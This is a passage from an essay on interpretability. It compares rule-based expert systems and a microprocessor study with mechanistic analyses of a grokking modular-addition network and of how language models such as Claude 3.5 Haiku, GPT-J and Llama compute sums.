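A one-bit adder shows that correlations can reveal very little. If we ignore the carry, its output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, which is the same rule the odd-and-even machine follows. When all four combinations of inputs are equally common, the output is 1 half the time whether a given input is 0 or 1. So the output is uncorrelated with either input, even though the two together determine it completely.

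These analyses did not reveal the chip's design because they went straight from single transistors to whole games. Jonas's *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?* shows the levels in between. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders are part of an arithmetic unit that works with the registers and an instruction decoder. An engineer explains each level in terms of the one below. Neither a lesion map nor a tuning curve shows where one gate ends and the next begins.

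The choice of behaviours made this worse. The 6502's behaviour depends mostly on the program in its memory, and the chip would run a spreadsheet as readily as Space Invaders, so three games are a poor sample of what it can do. This is a general difficulty with machines that have read/write memory. In such machines, one store can hold any value for any purpose. Gallistel values this flexibility, but it also means that the same register can hold a score at one moment and a screen position at the next.

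In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster calls the paper controversial. Brains aren't designed like chips, and a good experimenter would choose better tests than three commercial games. Jonas and Kording do limit their criticism to methods that scientists use naively. The result still shows that even when a machine has a clear explanation, an enormous amount of accurate data may not be enough to find it.

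### Whether better documentation or methods would help

A defender of rules can say that none of this counts against the architecture. MYCIN's developers should have written down their reasons, DEC should have organised its rules sooner, and Jonas and Kording used the wrong tools. Better work would make all three machines clear, and they would still be classical systems.

This is convincing for the chip. Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level". Even someone without the design documents could learn more than the three games allow by running one program that only adds and another that only copies. Transistors that the first needs and the second doesn't would probably belong to the adder. But a defender of networks can give the same answer, since researchers have also developed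 methods for finding structure in trained networks. The chip's one advantage is that people designed it in levels, so we know in advance that a short description exists, while we can only hope that one exists for a trained network or a brain.

The answer is less convincing for XCON. The 1980 rewrite made the rules clearer, but seven years later there were about twelve times as many and DEC was rewriting them again. RIME was a sensible repair, though Soloway and colleagues assessed only its potential, while DEC was still writing the new version. Neumann concludes, more radically, that rules are poorly suited to tasks where the overall order of steps matters, and recommends building configuration programs around a hierarchy of valid configurations instead. Such programs would still have a classical architecture, but rules would no longer be central. A defender who accepts this no longer claims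 that separate, readable rules make a system clear, and relies instead on good organisation, which a network can also have.

MYCIN is the hardest case for the defender, because NEOMYCIN was a serious attempt at this repair. It succeeded with much of the strategy. But Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their rules were for, so even a careful reader couldn't have found this information in the rules. Some of the arbitrary order also moved up to some of NEOMYCIN's meta-rules because, as Clancey admits, nobody had a theory of which should come first. And neither NEOMYCIN nor the other expert systems Clancey reviewed used the underlying medical or scientific reasons when they reasoned.

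Better record-keeping could not have supplied all of those reasons either. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or did so only slowly and tentatively. Any reason they gave would have needed a reason of its own. The account of tetracycline and teeth, for example, soon leads to the chemistry of how the drug binds, and someone has to decide where to stop, depending on what the listener already knows. By 1993, Clancey regarded such explanations as design rationales that people construct after the fact. They help later readers interpret and improve a rule, but they don't prove it correct.

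Clancey could at least ask the people who wrote MYCIN's rules about them, whereas learned weights have no author to ask. This advantage comes from human authorship rather than from the use of rules. A network that Tracr compiles from a human-written program also has it, but a list of rules that a computer learns from data does not.

### How the machines do on the tests

MYCIN is fairly easy to decode because its symbols are medical terms, but its numbers are less clear. Clancey found that a certainty factor generally mixes how likely a cause is with how important it is to treat, so 0.4 might mean a fairly likely cause or an unlikely but dangerous one. Gallistel made a similar complaint about synapses. The meanings of MYCIN's words could also shift, as when its authors came to use "significance" both for evidence of infection and for a culture free of contamination. Anyone who knows binary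 can read the number in a 6502 register, but only someone who knows the program can tell what it represents.

A doctor could follow one chain of MYCIN's rules in a few minutes. R1 typically took about 1,000 steps to configure an order. A person following them at a minute each would need about 17 hours, and would also have to check at every step that no other rule should fire first. The 6502's instructions are each simple, but it carries out roughly 300,000 of them in a second of play, which would take a person about 200 days at the same rate.

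The rule programs are harder to decompose than they look. Each rule is a separate sentence that a maintainer can delete or edit, but its effect depends on the rules around it, as the two rules for circuit boards show. NEOMYCIN is easier to decompose than MYCIN because a maintainer can change the strategy without changing the medical knowledge. The chip decomposes very well into gates, adders and registers, but very badly into transistors dedicated to particular games.

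MYCIN's displays of its rules were unsatisfying partly because they were faithful. "Tetracycline stains children's teeth" explains the advice much better than "the patient is under eight", but it didn't produce the advice, because nothing in MYCIN represents teeth. It explains why people wrote the rule. Medical students used a similar explanation to remember that bacterial meningitis lowers the glucose in spinal fluid. They imagined the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists later showed that this isn't what happens, though the image still helps students remember the rule. The four tests measure how well people can understand what a system does, and MYCIN could pass all of them without giving GUIDON's students any reason to think that its rules were right.

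## A small network that learned modular arithmetic

People wrote the rules of MYCIN and R1 and designed every gate of the 6502, but the small network in this section learned its method for modular addition from examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out from its weights how it gets its answers. Their explanation is unusually short and well tested for a trained network.

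The task is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after a division. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. Nanda and colleagues used 113 instead of 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The schoolbook rule is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more.

The network was a one-layer transformer with 512 units in its middle layer and about 226,000 weights. It received the two numbers as arbitrary labels, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, and scored each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

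### Adding by rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. For a modulus *p* and a whole number *k*, called the frequency, the number *a* gets the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. In Nanda and colleagues' account, the method has four steps:

1. Represent *a* and *b* by the cosines and sines of their angles, *A* and *B*.
2. Combine them with the identities cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* and sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*.
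3. For each possible answer *c*, use the results to compute the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*). It reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
4. Do this for several frequencies, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

Take *p* = 7, *a* = 5, *b* = 4 and *k* = 1. One step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
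| 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| 5 + 4 | 462.9°, the same as 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |

The first identity gives the last cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22. The angle 102.9° is two steps around the circle, so the answer is 2. In the third step, *c* = 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score about 0.62, and the other answers score below zero.

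With a modulus of 113, one frequency isn't enough in practice. At *k* = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could put one of them ahead. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answer is 16 places away. It scores 0.99, 0.96 and 0.94 at frequencies 14, 35 and 42, but only 0.34 at 41 and −0.65 at 52, for a total of about 2.6.

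### The evidence

A network could use any of 56 frequencies with this modulus. Nanda and colleagues found that only six were more than negligible in the weights that represent the input numbers, and that the rest of the network made significant use of five. They then fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to the network's scores, of which there were about 1.4 million, and this formula explained 95 percent of the variation. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on the test pairs fell.

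The middle layer also fits the account. The weights from this layer to the output have ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The layer's activity along these directions closely approximates cos(*A* + *B*) and sin(*A* + *B*). Of the 512 units, 433 respond mostly to a single frequency, and replacing their activity with fitted formulas increased the error by only 3 percent.

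The evidence so far is mostly correlational, and correlations were misleading in the 6502, but Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously damaged performance, whereas removing everything else cut the error by 70 percent. When they removed the ten directions from the middle layer's activity, the network did worse than uniform guessing. These results would be hard to explain if the waves were only a by-product.

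### The late jump

The network got the training pairs right early on but kept failing on the other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on those pairs then quickly became almost perfect. Researchers call this "grokking". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

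Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for them in earlier versions. They tested each version with only those frequencies left in, and again with them taken out.

| Passes through the data | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises the training pairs and makes no use of the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Taking out the five does more and more damage, while the ordinary training and test errors stay flat |
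| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade and the test error suddenly drops |

The circular method was therefore mostly in place before the jump. The cause seems to be weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. The circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does, and the networks never made the jump without weight decay or something similar.

Beckmann and Queloz see this as a change from memorised facts to a compact circuit that connects them. Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast a speaker who has a list of sentences with one who can analyse them. Here a single network seems to go from the first state to the second.

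These measurements work only in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely for grokking, but that they typically work out the finished mechanism first and then look for it in earlier versions of the network. Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when a jump would come. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) measures the share of the variation in the network's hidden activity that depends only on *a* + *b*, which requires less knowledge of the finished network.

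### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock and found that a similar network used a different method. In a normal transformer, attention varies with the input, which helps the network multiply one number's cosine by the other's. Zhong and colleagues trained a network with constant attention, using a modulus of 59. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it then took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. The midpoint's angle, measured from the centre, is either halfway between the two numbers' angles or exactly opposite that, so doubling it gives the angle of the sum. They called this method the Pizza because it works inside the circle.

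The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|, so it depends on how far apart the two numbers are. With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2, but the multiplier is 0.90 for the first pair and 0.22 for the second, so the right answer's lead over its neighbours shrinks from 0.34 to 0.08. The method works worst for opposite points, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network handles this by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. One circle gave 32.8 percent accuracy and three gave 91.4 percent.

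When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, the Clock formula might have looked like a decent fit.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They compared hundreds of trained networks and also examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the one thought to use the Clock, the signals entering the middle layer formed the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network.

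This is good evidence against the second step of the account above, in which the network multiplies cosines and sines before the middle layer. It doesn't refute the formula for the final scores, which a network could approximate in another way. Zhong and colleagues also measured differences between their two networks, so the networks may share a basic design without being identical.

### Inside the middle layer

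Nanda and colleagues said they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. Almost two years later, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the middle layer was still a black box. Earlier work had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its units turned the inputs into the outputs.

Yip and colleagues answered this for Pizza networks. For a given frequency, each unit receives a wave that depends on half the angle of *a* + *b*, with a shift of its own. The unit sets the negative part of the wave to zero and passes on the rest, weighted by a second wave whose shift is twice as large. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units' outputs is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each unit. The exact area is ⅔ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), a cosine that no unit computes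 alone.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled shifts in a simpler network without attention. They describe the sum as a majority vote, in which evenly spread units cancel one another's noise. They also found that one frequency comes to dominate each unit during training, and it tends to be the one that happened to start out large and with well-matched shifts. So these starting values may be the only reason one network uses frequencies 14 and 35 and another doesn't. Their proofs mostly concern units that square their input, which real networks rarely use.

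### One account or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks follow one template, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 is 10. A prime such as 113 can't be factored into smaller numbers this way, but each frequency still narrows down the plausible answers, and only one is plausible at every frequency. The answer 16 places from the correct one is plausible at frequencies 14, 35 and 42, but not at 52.

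The template predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this. But the template covers so many networks partly because it leaves out how each one computes the answer. The researchers also found that the simplest networks learn every possible frequency, and that an extra layer or a trainable representation of the inputs reduces this to a few, though they don't know why.

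Researchers have disagreed more about related networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) treated the trigonometric method as a special case of a general method that would also cover tasks such as combining two ways of shuffling five objects. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the shuffling experiments with the same set-up and came to different conclusions. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both papers had missed much of the networks' internal structure.

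### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a way to grade explanations. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works. Someone with that understanding should be able to prove nearly as much with far fewer calculations.

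Testing the network with modulus 113 on every pair takes 12,769 runs. Suppose instead that someone has proved that its scores never differ from the sum of five equal cosines by more than 1.2. The sum is 5 for the right answer and at most 2.6 for any other, so the right answer always gets the highest score. Checking those values of the sum takes 56 short calculations, because the sum depends only on how far *c* is from the right answer, but proving the bound of 1.2 is harder.

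Gross and colleagues tested the idea on an easier task, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small transformers without a middle layer. These networks attend much more strongly to larger numbers and then copy the number they attend to. The figures below are averages over all 151.

| Proof | Calculations (approximate) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
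| Uses the network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also uses the account of what each path does | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they use worst-case bounds for anything the explanation leaves out. Many small errors cancel in the real network, but the shorter proofs can't rule out that they add up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. This seems a serious obstacle for larger networks, where errors can build up over many layers.

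Yip and colleagues used the method on modular addition. They bounded the error of their rectangles without running every pair, though they counted any error below 100 percent of the area as meaningful, which is a lenient standard. In the work on shuffles, the proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed did not fit the proposed explanation. This is an advantage over a good fit, because the method exposed cases where the explanation was wrong.

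A short proof may not mean that people understand the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, but measures simplicity by how few steps a computer needs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) instead judges explanations by the length of their descriptions, but notes that the standard measure assumes unlimited computing power and so models people poorly. The proofs are also laborious to write. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have written them by hand, which is the main obstacle to using them on larger models. The paper explores building them from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activity as a few features.

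### Why this network was a good candidate

Mathematicians understood the structure of modular addition long before anyone trained a network on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the task looks like a large table of separate facts but becomes simple when described with waves. Researchers could therefore use the Fourier transform, a standard tool for finding waves, on every part of the network.

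The right tool isn't always so obvious. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) trained the same kind of network to multiply modulo 113, and the network's test error dropped suddenly at about the same stage of training. Multiplication becomes addition if we write each number as a power of the same base and add the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so 4 × 5 is 3⁹, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. If the network uses waves in these exponents, a search for waves in the ordinary order of the numbers would probably find nothing regular.

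Even with the right mathematics, the analysis took what Nanda and colleagues call "significant amounts of manual effort". The result carries over to some extent. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports the same kind of circuit in a model trained on a longer task that combines assigning values to variables with adding them. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to the field, and the largest one that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. ARC's standard is demanding, but the contrast with the modular arithmetic network, which has 226,000 weights, suggests that regular structure matters more than size, as it did in the insect brain.

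### Applying the four tests to the network

The network's representations are easy to decode once someone has found its frequencies. In the example with modulus 7, the coordinates −0.22 and 0.97 always represent 2, and 2 always has those coordinates. This is the two-way code that Gallistel asked for, and it is spread over many units. But another training run may produce different frequencies, so the code has to be worked out separately for each network.

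A person can work out one sum in a few seconds with the schoolbook rule. They can also follow the circular method with a calculator, but this takes 565 cosines, five for each of the 113 possible answers. Following the network itself is impractical, because the middle layer alone has 131,072 connections, which would take about 15 days at ten seconds each.

The frequencies are separate parts with a clear role, and researchers can remove them one at a time. But this separation doesn't make the task easy to change. Someone using the schoolbook rule can switch to remainders on division by 112 by replacing one number, while nearly all the network's weights would have to change, because the modulus affects the spacing of every wave.

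The schoolbook rule matches the network's answers almost perfectly, but it misdescribes how the network gets them. It doesn't involve circles and can't explain why removing frequency 42 does so much damage. The formula for the scores is much more faithful, and the interventions support it. But even when the formula fitted 95 percent of the variation, researchers still disagreed about how the signals reach the middle layer and didn't know what the units there do with them.

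## How a language model adds two numbers

The parts that add are much harder to find and explain in a large language model than in a network trained only on modular arithmetic, because the language model uses the same units for sums, grammar and facts about basketball. Researchers have still produced three detailed accounts of how language models work out sums like 36 + 59. In one, the model runs two pathways in parallel. In another, it combines many small rules of thumb, and in the third, it rotates its internal representations of the numbers.

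### Three features in two units

Many units in language models respond to several unrelated things, so no single label fits them. The usual explanation is superposition. As in the compressed Tracr transformer, the layer has more features than units, so the features have to share. A feature here is a direction in the layer's activity. Two units have room for only two directions at right angles, but three directions fit if they are 120° apart:

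| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 helps represent all three features. If its activity is −0.5, either B or C might be present, and only unit 2's activity shows which.

We read a feature back by multiplying each of its two numbers by the activity of the matching unit and adding the results. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Setting negative readings to zero leaves only A, at the right strength. If A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The same step leaves A and B, but at half their strength. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

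*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, whereas a purely linear readout always misses at least half the variation in each.

Units can have several meanings even without superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, this happens when features are at right angles to each other but their directions don't line up with the units, as in the mixed version of the odd-and-even network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports little superposition in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, which may be one reason why such networks are easier to analyse than language models.

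### Sparse autoencoders

In a real layer, nobody knows the feature directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to learn them from many samples of the layer's activity. In the version that Bereska and colleagues use, the encoder turns the activity *x* into a list of feature strengths *z*:

*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*W* has one row of weights for each feature, *b* is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity from a dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, with more directions than the layer has units:

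*x*′ = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights and the dictionary to reduce this loss:

loss = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, and *λ* sets how much it counts.

Suppose the dictionary contains A, B and C from the table, *λ* is 0.1, and the activity is (1, 0). The strengths (1, 0, 0) rebuild the activity exactly, with a loss of 0.1. The strengths (2, 1, 1) also rebuild it exactly, because the three directions add up to zero, but the penalty raises the loss to 0.4. Training therefore favours the description with one feature. The penalty also makes the autoencoder's strengths slightly too low. A strength of 0.95 for A gives a loss of 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975, which is less than the 0.1 for the correct strength of 1.

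After training, researchers look at the texts that make a feature active and give it a label.

### From features to a graph

A transformer's attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. A sparse autoencoder can describe the activity at one point in the network but not how an MLP produced it. A transcoder has the same basic design but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so researchers can substitute it for the MLP.

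In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used a variant in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the output of the MLPs in that layer and every later layer. They trained 30 million such features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. On average, about 235 were active at each token (a word, part of a word or number).

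A replacement model is the original model with these features in place of its MLPs. For a smaller, 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original in about 50 percent of cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The features' reconstruction error was 21.7 percent for Haiku and 11.5 percent for the test model.

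Ameisen and colleagues reduce this gap by studying one prompt at a time. They build an attribution graph in four steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale activity between layers.
2. At each layer and token, they add an error node, which supplies whatever the features failed to reconstruct.
3. They multiply each active feature's strength by the weight that links it to a later feature. A strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 give an arrow of size 2, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
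4. They remove the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.

After the second step, the output matches the original model's exactly, but only because the error nodes make up any remaining difference. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the graph can't show where their contribution comes from. It also can't show why the model attends to one token and not another. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows that option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

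The third step typically leaves millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. The fourth cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The addition example is one of these successes.

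### Two pathways to 95

Addition is a good subject for this method because researchers can test every case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. For 36 + 59, they found two main pathways, which look like this in simplified form:

| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One number is near 57 | One number ends in 9 |
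| Lookup | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The labels on the left are only approximate. But if the first pathway narrows the sum to any ten consecutive numbers, such as 89 to 98, exactly one of them ends in 5. The model then doesn't have to carry anything, because the size estimate already rules out 85.

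The lookup stage is necessary because a feature only adds a contribution from each number and becomes active if the result passes a threshold. Suppose a feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these use the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also have to be active for at least one of those. It therefore can't respond only to a total of 5 until an earlier stage has combined particular pairs of numbers.

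Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same kinds of features as before. Haiku's explanation is partly right, since the model does look up the result of 6 + 9, but nothing in the pathways corresponds to carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. Lipton's game-playing system had a similar problem. (If Haiku had written out the column steps before answering, it might actually have used them, but here the answer came first.)

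### Testing the pathways

Since a graph describes the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. They reversed the activity of one group of features at a time:

- Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 shut down the last-digit pathway but left the size pathway mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9.
- Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, although 6 + 6 would give 92.
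- Reversing the rough-size features disrupted the size pathway and left the last-digit pathway alone.
- Reversing the lookup features for 6 + 9 spread the answers over a range of about five.

These results are good evidence that the pathways are largely separate. But the answer 98 is less informative than it looks, because column addition would also give 98 if a 9 replaced the 6. The last result is better evidence against a carry, since losing a carried 1 should have lowered the answer by ten.

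The setup of these experiments makes their results somewhat more likely to match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed and chose the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect. The intervention method also forces some of the changes in later features to agree with the graph, so the changes in Haiku's answers are the most convincing evidence.

Haiku also uses the same 6 + 9 lookup feature in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, when it predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering starts from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This resembles the flexible reuse that Gallistel says brains need, though the network reuses a step of a computation rather than a stored value that other parts can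 fetch.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights. But Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented the method, and their software works with open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already described something similar in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), without training a dictionary of features. They studied individual units in four open models: two versions of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, about 200 units per layer (1.5 percent) were enough for each of the four basic operations.

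Many of these units follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one unit is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Suppose a second unit raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raises those of answers from 140 to 165. The first two both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, but 158 is the only answer whose score all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work independently and in no particular order.

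Researchers sorted 91 percent of the important units into types of rule. When they switched off all the units of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent. Accuracy fell less on problems that didn't fit. Switching off 25 units per layer, chosen to match a particular problem, reduced accuracy to nearly zero. However, the sorting was loose, because a unit counted as following a rule if its strongest responses overlapped by about 60 percent with the problems the rule covers, and people had chosen the types of rule by looking at the units.

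The rules also help explain mistakes. The problems that Llama got wrong had slightly more matching units than the ones it got right, but those units gave the correct answer less total support. In Pythia, the rules appeared gradually during training, without the sudden jump that Nanda and colleagues saw in modular addition.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that a number's position combines a straight line with several circles. They call this shape a helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so a number goes once round the circle of period 10 for every ten steps. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle:

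| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

As in the modular arithmetic network, one circle isn't enough in practice. Neighbouring numbers on the last circle are only 3.6° apart, and the smaller circles help rule out 94 and 96.

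To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with one number changed, then put back the activity for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Putting back only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore contains most of the information GPT-J needs for addition. It did less well than a general-purpose summary of the activity on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably isn't the model's whole representation of a number.

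In GPT-J, attention copies the codes for both numbers to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the code for the sum, and later layers turn this code into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the Clock method in small networks, but they couldn't isolate that calculation.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The heuristics and helix accounts mostly describe the same process at different levels. For example, a unit that is active for odd sums follows a simple rule, but it could also be one of the units that produce the circle of period 2. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia, so a difference in models can't fully explain why their accounts differ. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar connection in Haiku, whose two pathways look like high- and low-precision versions of the calculation on circles. But some of Haiku's features,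 such as one for numbers that begin with 9, don't fit this description.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the most direct link between units and circles. They identified 28 MLP units in one layer of Llama 3.1 that divide into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each unit contributes an arrow on its group's circle, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points at the angle of the sum. Switching off all 28 units reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other MLP units in the layer reduced it only to 86 percent.

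The same units help Llama answer questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from this question into an ordinary sum, Llama tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. They also found a clue to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Each unit in Llama's MLPs multiplies two quantities, and in about 17 of the 28 units, one quantity depends on the month or hour and the other on how far to count forward. Trigonometric identities need such products. In plain sums, the split between the two quantities was less clear, and the study covers only one model.

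Researchers still disagree about whether this process counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use a single coherent algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a definite procedure. The neat groups in Llama support the second view for at least one step. Still, units that each follow a rough rule could together approximate a procedure without carrying it out exactly, which seems to fit all the evidence best.

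Newer models have similar number codes. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-OSS, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-Linear. But they found the same waves in counts of how often each number appears in text. They also trained an older kind of recurrent network, and its waves of period 10 were stronger than a transformer's. Yet a linear classifier given that network's number codes could do no better than guess each number's last digit. So finding waves in a newer model isn't enough to show that it adds by rotation. Interventions like those on GPT-J and Llama 3.1 are much better evidence.

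### Comparison with column addition

Column addition starts from the right, adds one pair of digits at a time and carries a 1 when a total reaches ten. The language models in these studies instead do the parts of a sum in parallel. Llama 3.1 also receives every number up to 999 as a single token, so it would have to work out the digits before it could add them in columns. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models given one digit at a time might work differently.

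Longer numbers pose another difficulty, because a model that writes its answer from left to right must take the final digits into account before it writes the first one. For example, 3,636 + 6,364 is 10,000, but 3,636 + 6,363 is 9,999. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined the activity of models as they added several long numbers. The activity formed a cluster for each digit of the answer, and within each cluster it separated by the incoming carry. So language models can represent carries in longer sums, even though Haiku's pathways for 36 + 59 don't include a carry.

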